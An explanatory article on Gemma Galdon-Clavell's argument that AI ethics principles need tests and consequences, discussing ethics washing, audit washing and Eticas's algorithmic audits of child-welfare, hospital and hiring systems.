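# Gemma Galdon-Clavell's critique of AI ethics principles and ethics washing

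## Who Galdon-Clavell is and what the critique is aimed at

Gemma Galdon-Clavell, the Spanish founder of the auditing organisation Eticas, argues that published statements of AI ethics change little on their own. A promise that a system will be fair helps the people it scores only if someone can test whether it is fair and someone has to act if it isn't. She has made this argument since at least 2020, at first mostly about companies and later about regulators and the institutions that pay for AI.

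### From public space to algorithms

Galdon-Clavell came to AI from the social sciences. She studied contemporary history and public management, and her doctorate at the Autonomous University of Barcelona dealt with surveillance, security and urban policy. On a 2021 podcast for Response-ability, a summit on socially responsible technology, she described how she went from an early interest in public spaces to the doctorate in 2012 and then to founding Eticas. Her background shows in her complaint, made more than once, that companies ask engineers to write software for social problems they haven't been trained to understand.

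Eticas has two parts, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026). (Her papers print the surname without a hyphen.) The commercial practice, Eticas.ai, conducts algorithmic audits for public and private clients. An algorithmic audit is a structured, independent examination of a specific system's data, behaviour or effects that produces documented findings. The nonprofit Eticas Foundation uses the methods and experience from that paid work to produce published research, open guides and audits run with affected communities. Mozilla, which honoured Galdon-Clavell in its Rise25 awards in 2024, describes Eticas.ai as venture-backed and says it has a software platform, ITACA, that automates the analysis and monitoring of a system's impact. Galdon-Clavell co-founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a professional body, in November 2022 and is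 now its president.

So she sells the remedy she recommends. A rule requiring outside audits would bring work to Eticas and standing to the association, and her figures need to be read with that in mind. In *Auditing for algorithmic discrimination* (Computer Weekly, August 2020), Sebastian Klovig Skelton reports her estimate that 99% of the algorithms she came across had a messy and badly documented back end. This is a spoken estimate about systems that reach an auditor, and it may not hold for others. But few critics of AI ethics have had as much direct contact with working systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say Eticas has done several hundred audits and assessments over a decade, and they disclose her presidency of the association in a footnote.

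### Principles, ethics boards and ethics washing

AI ethics principles are published statements of the values that an organisation says its AI will respect. In *AI experts question tech industry’s ethical commitments*, a Computer Weekly feature from late 2022, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, notes that fairness, transparency, privacy and autonomy appear in some form in almost every list. According to the feature, these documents began to proliferate around 2018, the year the University of Montreal produced its Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. Companies, government agencies and nonprofits have all written them, and most are not binding. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Computer Weekly that companies are pushed to honour their principles mainly by bad publicity, and that even this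 rarely affects their share price.

Companies are still publishing new AI principles, though more slowly. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses large companies, found nine that reported AI principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. Oracle, Spotify and Uber still had none. The Alliance wants every highly digitised company to publicly explain its stance on ethical AI. Its count measures how many have done so, but not how their systems behave.

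An ethics board is a group that an organisation appoints to advise it on ethical questions, often without power to stop a project. The example critics cite most readily is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March 2019. The council was to help Google put its AI Principles into practice by considering hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members, unpaid volunteers from outside the company, were to meet four times a year, and Google's research and development teams were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, because people inside and outside the company objected to its membership. In December 2019 the journalist Karen Hao, writing in MIT Technology Review, called the affair "the most acute example" of ethics washing in AI.

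Ethics washing means using ethical language or bodies to appear responsible, or to avoid regulation, without changing conduct. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes how "ethics" had been used to promote deregulation and self-regulation, to the point where people in technology policy identified the word with companies' shallow appearances of good behaviour.

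Writers disagree about whether the charge of ethics washing concerns motives or conduct. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) review the definitions in use in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*. Some definitions are based on intention, meaning that the company talks about ethics for publicity or to hold off legislation, while others are based on behaviour, meaning that the company does not do what it said it would. They choose the behavioural definition because outsiders can observe what a company does but can seldom establish why.

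They then ask how anyone could tell a working ethics office from a symbolic one, and their answer is power, meaning the ability to get others in the organisation to do what they would not otherwise have done. On their account an office has power when it meets three conditions together:

- it helps the organisation cope with real uncertainty, such as how a new product will affect the people who use it;
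- the organisation could not easily replace it;
- its work is central enough that removing it would disrupt other departments.

By this measure, Google's council looks weak from the day it was announced, because it sat outside the company and no team would have had to follow its advice. But the case proves less than its fame suggests. The council was meant to meet quarterly and lasted nine days, so it had no time to give any advice that Google could ignore. It collapsed over the choice of its members. The only evidence that it lacked power is the terms Google set for it. The example comes from the general debate about AI ethics, not from Galdon-Clavell.

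### The argument from 2020 to 2026

Galdon-Clavell made her plainest statement early, when she told Computer Weekly, "I'm just tired of the principles." The quote appeared in a feature on auditing in the magazine's 25 August issue, *When algorithms don't play fair* (2020). She said that everyone already agreed algorithms should not discriminate, and that the work now was to make sure they didn't.

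The timing was good because exam authorities in Scotland and the rest of the UK had just used statistical models to produce pupils' results, and a public row had followed. Computer Weekly's *Ethics of AI algorithms under examination* pointed out that both authorities had published their models, but the models still gave unjust results to individual candidates. Publishing them went a long way towards meeting one of the most common principles, transparency, but did not protect the pupils.

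In a Forbes conversation from about the same time, Galdon-Clavell made a comparison she has kept using. An extract appears as *Make Algorithmic Audits As Ubiquitous As Seatbelts* by Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs that selected her in 2020. In it, she predicts that people will soon look back on the unaudited algorithms of 2020 as they would on a car sold without a seatbelt.

In 2021 she turned to the role of the state. On the Response-ability podcast she argued for enforceable regulation, saying in part that it lets people trust the technology. That September, at a seminar on algorithms and gender held by Spain's Instituto de las Mujeres (the national women's institute), she blamed public administrations for failing to control the industry and, according to the Spanish magazine La Marea, attributed the failure to laziness. She also described a practical substitute for statements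 of values. Eticas was working on an "algorithmic leaflet", similar to the label that grades a washing machine's efficiency or the leaflet in a box of medicine.

Renaissance Numérique interviewed Galdon-Clavell for *Actors' views* (2022) on 12 September 2022, while the European Parliament was discussing the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. In the interview, her complaint shifted from missing rules to existing rules that nobody carries out. In a late-2022 Computer Weekly feature, she added a point about incentives, saying that "you don't pay a price for being a bad player".

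In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund commissioned a report from her on the EU's investment in AI. The report extended her argument to public money by comparing what the EU says about trustworthy AI with the requirements in its funding calls. Sometime after the release of ChatGPT, she also recorded a podcast with the host Kevin Macnish, ITSPmagazine's *A conversation with Gemma Galdon Clavell, founder and CEO of Eticas*. The episode notes list audits, seatbelts and the legality of systems that scrape the internet for data, under the heading "making ethics real".

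*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (July 2026), which she wrote with Alexandra Magaard, extends the argument to Africa, Asia and Latin America and is addressed mainly to development and philanthropic funders. It also contains her most exact objection to frameworks built on principles, which is that they produce "commitments rather than findings". The paper listed as forthcoming a fairness audit of AI-assisted public employment by Galdon-Clavell and Usman Gohar. *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026, appears to be that study under a revised title. It is an audit of a public employment agency, carried out with the cooperation of Barcelona Activa.

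In the headlines of two Spanish newspaper interviews, Galdon-Clavell calls artificial intelligence not very intelligent (La Vanguardia, January 2021) and very poor in quality (El País, December 2023). This complaint is separate from the one about principles, though she connects the two. In the late-2022 feature, she said that Eticas auditors tend to find very rudimentary systems behind flashy advertising. She objected to developers promising grand things to secure funding, but not to the systems being rudimentary, since simpler algorithms make fewer mistakes.

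Her diagnosis changed over time. In 2020 she thought that most companies understood they had a problem but did not know how to fix it, and that the main barrier was that people had never heard of algorithmic auditing. She blamed the technology-ethics world, which had spent years on high-level principles and had been better at identifying problems than at offering solutions. If ignorance is the barrier, the remedy is publicity and training. By late 2022 she was saying that compliance was not that difficult and that the incentives were missing, which calls for someone with the authority to impose consequences. By 2026 she and Magaard were naming who that might be. The later diagnosis is harder to address, because a company can know all about audits and still see no reason to pay for one.

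The seatbelt comparison has remained throughout, but it is imperfect. A seatbelt protects the passenger who wears it, whatever the carmaker believes about safety. An audit is more like a crash test, because it protects nobody until someone repairs or withdraws the system that failed it. The comparison does support the point about values, since no buyer would accept a carmaker's statement of safety principles in place of a seatbelt.

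### Her vocabulary and other people's

Galdon-Clavell does not use the phrase "ethics washing" or discuss corporate ethics boards in the 2026 paper or in any of her remarks printed by Computer Weekly, La Marea and Renaissance Numérique. The term does appear in the late-2022 feature that quotes her, but Hanna uses it, and about a different issue. Hanna said that discussions of AI ethics leave out the low-paid workers who label the data, and that this omission "allows for a lot of ethics-washing".

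Galdon-Clavell herself uses plainer language, talking about principles and safeguards. Speaking to Renaissance Numérique, she described an "implementation gap" between legal duties and what organisations and regulators do, and criticised regulators who trust words when they should plan for "actions and facts". At the 2021 seminar, she said that society had allowed the technology industry a very unusual space free of accountability.

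Galdon-Clavell's complaint applies to more companies than an accusation of ethics washing does. That accusation means that a company's conduct does not match its talk, so Biddle and colleagues conclude that an organisation which behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing. Galdon-Clavell's complaint covers that organisation too, because its system is just as untested as that of a company with an ethics charter. It also covers sincere companies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe project teams that willingly opened their code and training data to Eticas and would have received no certificate, contract or funding for acting on every recommendation. These teams were not pretending, but the outcome still depended on their goodwill.

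Galdon Clavell is tired of principles but does not reject them. In 2018 and 2019, Eticas helped to write an ethics framework for AI in development programmes for the Inter-American Development Bank. Between 2022 and 2026 it worked with GIZ, the German development agency, to assess thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region under risk categories such as bias, privacy and reliability. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, those categories put into practice UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which is itself a statement of principles. The principles supply the categories, and the assessors have to find evidence on each one.

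## Why principles without tests or consequences fail

Galdon-Clavell has not set out her case against AI ethics principles as a formal argument. The version below is a reconstruction from her 2026 paper with Magaard and her interviews, and the wording is not hers. It has three premises:

1. Many statements of principle are so general that no system could fail to meet them.
2. Where no system can fail, there are no findings, so outsiders cannot tell an organisation that means what it says from one that does not.
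3. Where nobody rewards an organisation for keeping its principles or penalises it for breaking them, even a sincere organisation has little reason to follow through.

The conclusion is that publishing principles, on its own, does little to change how AI systems treat people.

### Principles that no system can fail

Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticize broad frameworks that appeal to fairness, transparency and accountability but "define no test, no metric, and no checkpoint". A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants a hiring tool rejects. A test specifies how to measure it and which results count as a failure. A checkpoint sets when someone has to run the test, for example before launch or after each update. If a framework has none of these, a developer can call a system fair and nobody can use the framework to show that it isn't.

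Whether a model counts as fair can depend on the metric. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. It scores 100 people from group A, of whom 50 would default, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 would. In both groups the model flags 80% of the people who would default and 20% of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are equal. But 40 of the 50 flags in group A are correct (80%), compared with 16 of the 32 in group B (50%). When default rates differ between groups, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot equalise both its error rates and the share of its flags that are correct, so a bank that has promised only to be "fair" can report whichever measure suits it.

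Luke Munn, a media scholar at Western Sydney University, finds the same looseness in other principles. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) gives the example of the Montreal Declaration's aim of promoting the well-being of all sentient creatures. Information technology helps people communicate and do business, but it also adds to carbon emissions, which harm other creatures. A developer could claim to honour the principle by considering only its effects on people.

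Guidelines are sometimes general for good reason. The right measure of fairness depends on what a system is for, so drafters may leave the measure open but still require each developer to choose one, explain the choice to users and test the system against it. Some guidelines do this, and the first premise does not apply to them. Detail alone is also not enough, since Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise New York City's law on hiring algorithms for measuring the wrong things.

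### What outsiders can see

Publishing a statement of values is about as easy for an organisation that doesn't intend to keep it as for one that does. Outsiders therefore have to look at conduct, and much of the conduct that matters happens inside software. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give an example from Buenos Aires, where the law allowed the city to use facial recognition only to search for people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, court-ordered technical examinations showed that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. Outsiders do sometimes learn the truth without a regular audit, but in this case two civil-society organisations had to go to court first.

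Governments that pay for AI have a similar problem. The EU has said it wants to be the world's "home of trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". In 2023 Eticas examined whether the EU's research funding programmes from 2007 to 2020 matched that ambition. The Living Library's *How public money is shaping the future of AI* puts AI spending through these programmes at €10 billion between 2014 and 2020, or 13.4% of the money available.

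In its best-known result, the European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* reports that only 30.3% of the EU's AI-related calls for grant proposals mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Eticas concluded that the EU was treating these issues as separate areas of study when it should have built them into calls generally. It also found that officials spent considerable time checking whether grant holders had fulfilled their contracts, but did not assess the social and economic effects of the AI projects the EU funded.

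The 30.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Fund acknowledges in its summary that the programmes had a rigorous ethics review, so a project could face hard questions even if its call never used the word "ethics", and a careless project could win money under a call that repeatedly mentioned trust. Many of the calls also predate the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which were published only in 2019. The figure measures how far the EU's stated priorities were reflected in the text of its calls. The missing impact assessment is more damaging, since without one the EU had little basis for saying whether its money had produced trustworthy AI.

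Horizon Europe, the programme that followed, deals with AI more directly. Karatzas (2022) presented AI as a new item in the table of ethics issues that applicants fill in, with due diligence required on the trustworthiness of every AI system that a project uses or develops. Applicants whose work involves AI must say whether it could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address them, according to the question reproduced in the European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*. Two ethics experts then screen most shortlisted proposals, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). A call's wording is therefore an even poorer guide to a project than it used to be. But the experts are judging a plan, and the last checks in the timeline in Fernandez-Ranada's *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026) take place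 while the project is running, which is too early to show what happens to people once somebody deploys the result.

Later studies support the finding about monitoring more than the one about wording. The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks EU spending, reported that the Commission had increased its funding for AI research but had no overview of the results. According to Pingen's *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts* (2024), the auditors also found that nobody monitored projects after they ended. The audit examined whether research reached the market, not whether it harmed anyone, but a funder that does not follow its projects cannot know either. The auditors recommended a consistent system for tagging AI spending. The Commission rejected the idea, according to EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), an article by the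 think tank Open Future.

Warso and Baumgartner (2025), in *Putting money where your mouth is?*, studied Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe programme and concluded that EU funding follows technology and hype more than public need. They criticise what the money is for, so the 30.3% figure still describes only the programmes that ended in 2020. Open Future adds that by 2025 the EU's vocabulary had moved from ethics and fundamental rights towards competitiveness and sovereignty. The earlier commitments were easy to replace because they had never been a condition of funding.

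Schivatcheva reads the same policy more favourably in *The European Union's AI Governance Agenda*, arguing that the EU gives ethics a distinctive priority and that its public investment is part of the evidence. This is compatible with what Eticas found. The EU can spend heavily on research into ethical AI, and Ideal-ist, a guide to Horizon Europe funding, lists a 2023 call with "trustworthy AI" in its title. Eticas complained that such work was kept separate.

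### Thirteen willing teams

The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from the thirteen Responsible AI Assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ through the agency's FAIR Forward initiative. The systems included a landslide warning model in Rwanda, crop mapping in the Indian state of Telangana and a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the assessments as light-touch and deliberately avoid calling them audits.

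Each assessment began with a survey and a discussion of scope. The assessors then analysed the system, held a detailed working session with the team and local experts, wrote a report on risks and remedies, and followed up. They found risks worth acting on in every system, and many were easy to fix because the systems were new. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, they recommended balancing the representation of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before release. The team behind the farming chatbot had worked hard on the accuracy of its answers, but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.

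The teams had willingly opened their systems, but nobody rewarded them for acting on the advice. The assessment guide acknowledges that whether a team fixes a problem depends on its commitment and resources.

This shows that the rewards were missing, but not that their absence stopped anyone from acting, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report how many recommendations the teams adopted. They say that the assessments helped teams take concrete action, which suggests that some followed through on goodwill. That goodwill may not have been entirely spontaneous, since GIZ was supporting the projects and they credit the funder with making the teams' openness possible. If so, the case is better evidence of what a funder can achieve than of what sincere developers do on their own.

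Munn cites an experiment that tested conduct more directly. McNamara and colleagues told software engineering students and professional developers to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. The experiment supports the claim that principles alone do little, but it did not test whether penalties for breaking the code would change behavior.

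### Objections from philosophers

Bietti warns that criticism of ethics washing can turn into "ethics bashing", which reduces moral philosophy to ethics boards, self-governance schemes and stakeholder groups. Critics who do this mistakenly regard ethics as a cover for bad behaviour, set it against political organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower talk about practical problems. Bietti sees ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies and question existing practices, including self-regulation.

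The objection applies to anyone who thinks that testing can replace moral reasoning. In the bank example, an auditor can calculate both measures of fairness exactly, but can't calculate which one the bank owes its applicants. That requires an argument about how much harm a wrongful refusal does and who should bear it. Galdon-Clavell's position allows for this, since she holds that principles need tests and that there must be a reason for choosing what to measure.

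A more radical proposal is to keep the moral questions but treat them as political ones. Its supporters think companies can easily exploit lists of principles because they are abstract. They draw on the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who worked on a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. The commissioners usually agreed about particular cases but differed when they turned to general moral reasoning. On this view, people should start with a specific practice and ask who is doing what to whom, and for whose benefit. They should ask these questions together, since one ethicist inside a company can seldom change how an industry makes money.

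Galdon-Clavell's preference for examining particular systems fits this approach well. But the political approach can lead people to reject a system, and testing error rates cannot settle whether anybody should score families or job seekers at all. An audit that starts from the system's stated purpose may never address that question.

In March 2026, Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, shared the disdain for ethics washing in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, comparing it to applying "a meaningless kitemark" (a British quality symbol on products). But Harcourt also raised a different worry, "us-washing", in which people condemn AI to avoid looking at themselves. Harcourt recalls a notice taped to a railway station till, telling staff to smile when they gave change. Harcourt argues that people who were already treating each other as instruments of customer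 satisfaction should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that imitate sympathy.

This is a useful caution for auditors, though it doesn't defend principles. A report on a faulty model can let the institution that wanted the model escape blame. Galdon Clavell and Magaard partly avoid this problem, because they say that in several projects their most important findings were about the organisation around the system, such as a lack of staff or authority to respond to its outputs. Harcourt's point about the kitemark applies to audits as well as ethics charters, since a certificate from a weak audit would be just as meaningless.

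### Untested or useless

Eticas's own work shows that Galdon-Clavell objects to principles that nobody tests. During the pandemic in 2020, Eticas built on its ethics framework for the Inter-American Development Bank to screen a group of AI systems whose developers wanted money to expand. The bank later adopted the screening as a permanent internal tool. The GIZ assessments also turned UNESCO's principles into checks, and in both cases a funder paid for that work.

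Munn goes further and calls AI ethics principles useless. The paper gives three reasons: they are meaningless, because people disagree about the terms; isolated, because the technology industry and computing courses largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. Munn also calls them dangerous, because they absorb money and expertise that could go to better work. The first and third reasons are close to Galdon-Clavell's premises. The argument about isolation is broader than hers, because an outside test can expose a harmful system even when the company's culture does not change.

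The claim about wasted resources is the weakest part of Munn's case. It depends on there being a fixed pool of money, so that every euro spent on principles is lost to auditing. The development bank's framework is a counterexample, because it prepared the way for paid screening. Munn's own alternatives also rely partly on principles. One of them, a method by Raji and colleagues, lets developers audit their work at each stage against their organisation's principles, which would be impossible if the principles were useless.

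Munn soon softened the claim. In a conversation published in Hendrix's *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (2022), Munn said that a professional code was not fruitless and could be a good starting point if engineers agreed on what a word such as "transparency" required in their own work. For policymakers, Munn recommended rewards and punishments, because "people do what they can get away with". That position is very close to Galdon-Clavell's.

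### Ethics boards

The argument applies only partly to ethics boards. Unlike a list of values, a board can examine a particular project and object to it, so its advice can be specific enough for a company to follow or ignore. But if the advice stays private, it does not help outsiders judge the company, and if managers can disregard it without penalty, the board does not solve the lack of consequences. Google's short-lived council, which had no veto, was open to that last criticism.

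The argument mostly does not apply to a board that has access to the system, a right to publish and the power to stop a launch. Boards can also answer to someone outside the organisation. In Horizon Europe, the experts who screen a proposal can decide whether the project needs an ethics adviser or board and what reporting the Commission should receive. Such a board may still give poor advice, but the project's funder has a way to find out.

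## What an audit checks, and when it can mislead

Galdon-Clavell would replace bare commitments with audits that follow a system from the choice of its data to its effects on people. At a conference that Eticas hosted in Barcelona in November 2022, she described such an audit as "an end-to-end inquiry into how a system works", according to Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits*. She also calls these audits socio-technical, because personal data comes from social processes and an auditor who ignores those processes will miss the harms.

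### How the audit works

Galdon Clavell (2024), in *AI Auditing*, sets out the method in a checklist that she wrote for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators. It has five steps:

1. The developers fill in a model card, which records the system's purpose, data sources, variables, known effects on different groups and the ways people can challenge a decision.
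2. The auditors draw a system map, showing how the model fits into the wider software and into the decisions that staff make with it.
3. They go through the moments at which bias can enter, from the choice of what to record about the world to the use of a prediction in a decision.
4. They define the groups at risk of discrimination and test for bias, for example by comparing the rates at which two groups receive a favourable result.
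5. For high-risk systems, they should also carry out an adversarial audit, which means collecting evidence from outside by interviewing users, gathering their data or creating fake profiles.

The auditors then write an internal report and a public one. Unlike financial auditors, they also propose fixes, monitor them and report on the results. This helps the system's owner, but it means the auditors partly judge their own advice.

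Much of this work concerns what happens before and after the model runs. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders give the example of an employer that hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. Both groups have a 50% success rate, so the employer passes a test that compares rates. An auditor who also compares the candidates with the local population will notice that hardly any women apply, and can look into why.

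*Applied and Filtered*, the audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, applies the method to real records. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. Between 2017 and 2022, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, while part-time jobs had no such gap. The ratio between the full-time rates is 0.76, and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact under US employment guidelines.

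The audit cannot establish what caused the gap. The records contained nothing about candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of them lacked the candidate's gender. Galdon-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap because analysts do the matching, but applicants' characteristics may have contributed, according to the paper's stated limitations. The audit also found, without needing statistics, that TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age and that nobody recorded whether they did.

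Galdon-Clavell and Magaard point out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's governance processes and documentation, not the behaviour of any system in use. An agency could hold the certificate, follow a written procedure for reviewing bias and still shortlist too few women for full-time work, so an outsider can't tell from the certificate how the agency's candidates fare. Good records do make an audit easier, though, and Galdon-Clavell complains that developers seldom document why they made their choices.

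### A model that scored 3.9 million children

The most detailed example is an audit that Eticas carried out in 2019 and 2020 for a Latin American ministry responsible for social and family policy. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit and secured broad access to the data. This makes it a second-party audit, in which outsiders do the work with the cooperation of the system's owner or funder. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name the country, for confidentiality.

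The system scored 3.9 million children, using 280 variables from seven government sources that included the census, school records and criminal records. Each month it produced priority lists for local childhood offices, with alerts for children at or above the 95th percentile of estimated risk.

Officials wanted to find children whose rights were at risk, but no database records that directly, so the developers needed a proxy, a recorded event that could stand in for it. They tested five and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. According to the auditors, the developers chose this proxy because the model could predict it best, although it was not the closest to a violation of rights. Many children suffer severe violations and never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model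 therefore pointed caseworkers towards children who resembled the agency's past cases.

The model's headline performance figure was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. This is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was separated has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, so 0.94 means that this model ranked children well. At the alert threshold the offices used, it found 73% of the children who were separated, not 94%.

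The following arithmetic is the author's own, not the audit's. It applies the audit's rates to 100,000 children, of whom about 3 in 1,000 are separated from their families, and assumes that exactly 5% receive an alert.

| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

A child with an alert is about 50 times as likely to be separated as a child without one, so the model scores very well on ranking. But it misses 81 of the 300 cases, and a caseworker who hears "94%" and sets aside every child without an alert will overlook them all.

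The area under the curve does not depend on how common the cases are, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right that the rarity of separation inflates the 0.94. Rarity does lower the share of alerts that are correct, and only about 4% of the alerts in the table are for children who are separated. The auditors recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate, but caseworkers would also need to know how many alerts are false alarms. Some of the children flagged in those false alarms may need help anyway, because separation is only a proxy.

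The developers had also deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, a common way to keep a promise not to discriminate, but the audit found that indigenous children still received higher predicted risk than other children (1.0 against 0.78). This can happen when other variables, such as income or place of residence, correlate with indigenous status. Leaving the variable out mainly made the difference harder to monitor, so the auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

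Higher scores alone do not prove discrimination. Indigenous children may have entered the programme more often, either because their families were poorer or because officials were quicker to intervene. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need error rates for each group and evidence about how officials decide. But the result does show that a model can score two groups differently even without data on who belongs to which.

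One simpler problem was that the model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Another was that the developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month. The 0.94 and 73% figures don't cover these children, so nobody knew how reliable their scores were.

### Hospital alerts in Brazil

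The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The IDB says the developer took part voluntarily. Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the positive predictions for men were correct, compared with 39.3% for women.

This could be partly because young women die less often than young men, if that is the case, just as the bank in the earlier example wrongly flagged more people in the group with fewer defaults. But the model also missed a disproportionate share of cases among women of this age, which a lower death rate does not explain. The auditors recommended warning staff that the system underestimates the risk for these women.

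Eticas used Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, in both the hospital and the child-welfare audits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues later criticised Aequitas and similar tools because they measure a model's outputs and can validate unfair systems. The child-welfare audit supports that criticism, because the auditors could not have found the poor choice of proxy, or the children missing from the training data, by comparing outputs alone.

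### Audits as the new ethics washing

Companies can publish empty audits as well as empty principles. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu call this audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to claim that a system is safe, fair or lawful. They give the example of the outside assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires from companies that have violated people's privacy. The assessors check a company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.

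Their longer case study is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors' final report, in July 2020, sharply criticised the company's decisions on hate speech and on posts by President Trump. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would not make every change they called for. The audit is a weaker example of audit washing than the Google assessment, because the auditors did not clear Facebook, but it is better evidence that a company can commission a critical audit and then choose which parts to act on.

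Goodman and Tréhu want common standards so that a company cannot choose an easy test. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* reports that they think it is "not ideal" for auditors to propose their own. Eticas does this, using its own method and list of risks. Common standards also have drawbacks. At the Barcelona conference, the digital rights academic Michael Veale warned against handing political choices about fundamental rights to technical standards bodies, and Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, feared that auditors would follow checklists instead of investigating.

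The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, objects to making audits the centre of AI policy. It argues that technology companies accept audits readily because they can absorb the cost of the procedures, while a rule that bans a practice would force them to change. It also finds the benchmarks for socio-technical audits vague. The same criticism could be made of Galdon Clavell's checklist, which requires auditors to deal with impact, proportionality and participation before a system can pass, but sets no threshold for any of them. She and Magaard criticise frameworks of principles for the same vagueness.

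Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) take the argument further in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. They discuss an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by their predicted future costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. An auditor who accepted predicting cost as the goal could have certified the algorithm as accurate. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering". They want auditors to establish who chose the goal, who controls the system, who benefits from it or is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision.

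The French writer Hubert Guillaud worries that audits will become the only tool for regulating AI and will lose their force through overuse. In *Auditer l’IA*, Guillaud (2026) recalls that journalists showed in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers target people in discriminatory ways. The US Justice Department reached a settlement six years later, in 2022, for about $115,000. Facebook also had to remove the feature and accept regular independent audits.

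### Galdon-Clavell's answers

Galdon-Clavell shares some of these worries. In an interview for Catalunya Europa's *8M*, she says that the EU's data protection law has allowed "a kind of legal-compliance theatre", in which organisations produce impact assessments for systems that then don't work properly. She proposes judging systems by their outcomes. She compares AI to a medicine, which regulators control during development, in clinical trials and after it reaches the market.

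An auditor who looks at outcomes is harder to satisfy with paperwork and more likely to notice a badly chosen goal. The child-welfare auditors noticed one, so the objection about accepting an institution's goal does not fully apply to Eticas. But evidence of outcomes is often missing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge that developers have no incentive to collect data on impact and that the organisations using a system often can't. The Barcelona employment agency, for example, did not systematically collect data on what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer.

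When a system's owner refuses access, Galdon-Clavell would turn to the people affected. Auditors can combine those people's data with public statistics to work out how the system probably behaves. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide 2023* (2023) lists affected communities, journalists and researchers as possible auditors. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Eticas worked this way with victims of gender violence on VioGén, a Spanish risk-assessment system, after the interior ministry declined an audit. At the Barcelona conference, Galdon-Clavell also argued that outside audits can expose official audits that were only a tick-box exercise.

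Affected people can tell auditors about problems the auditors would not have thought to test for. But AI Now objects that this gives the most work to the people with the fewest resources, and the Eticas Foundation itself criticises crowdsourced audits for shifting the burden onto them. An auditor can reduce the problem by paying participants and doing the analysis. Participants still gain little if they cannot force a change. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, told the conference that an assessment should give harmed people a basis for demanding change.

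Galdon Clavell's third answer is publication. Her checklist calls for a public document from every audit, and the foundation says in *Community-Led AI Audits* that it publishes the data from its community-led work. Publication lets other people check the method and notice a narrow scope, but it does not oblige anyone to act. Diakopoulos (2026) makes the general point in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information, which regulators, courts or citizens then have to use.

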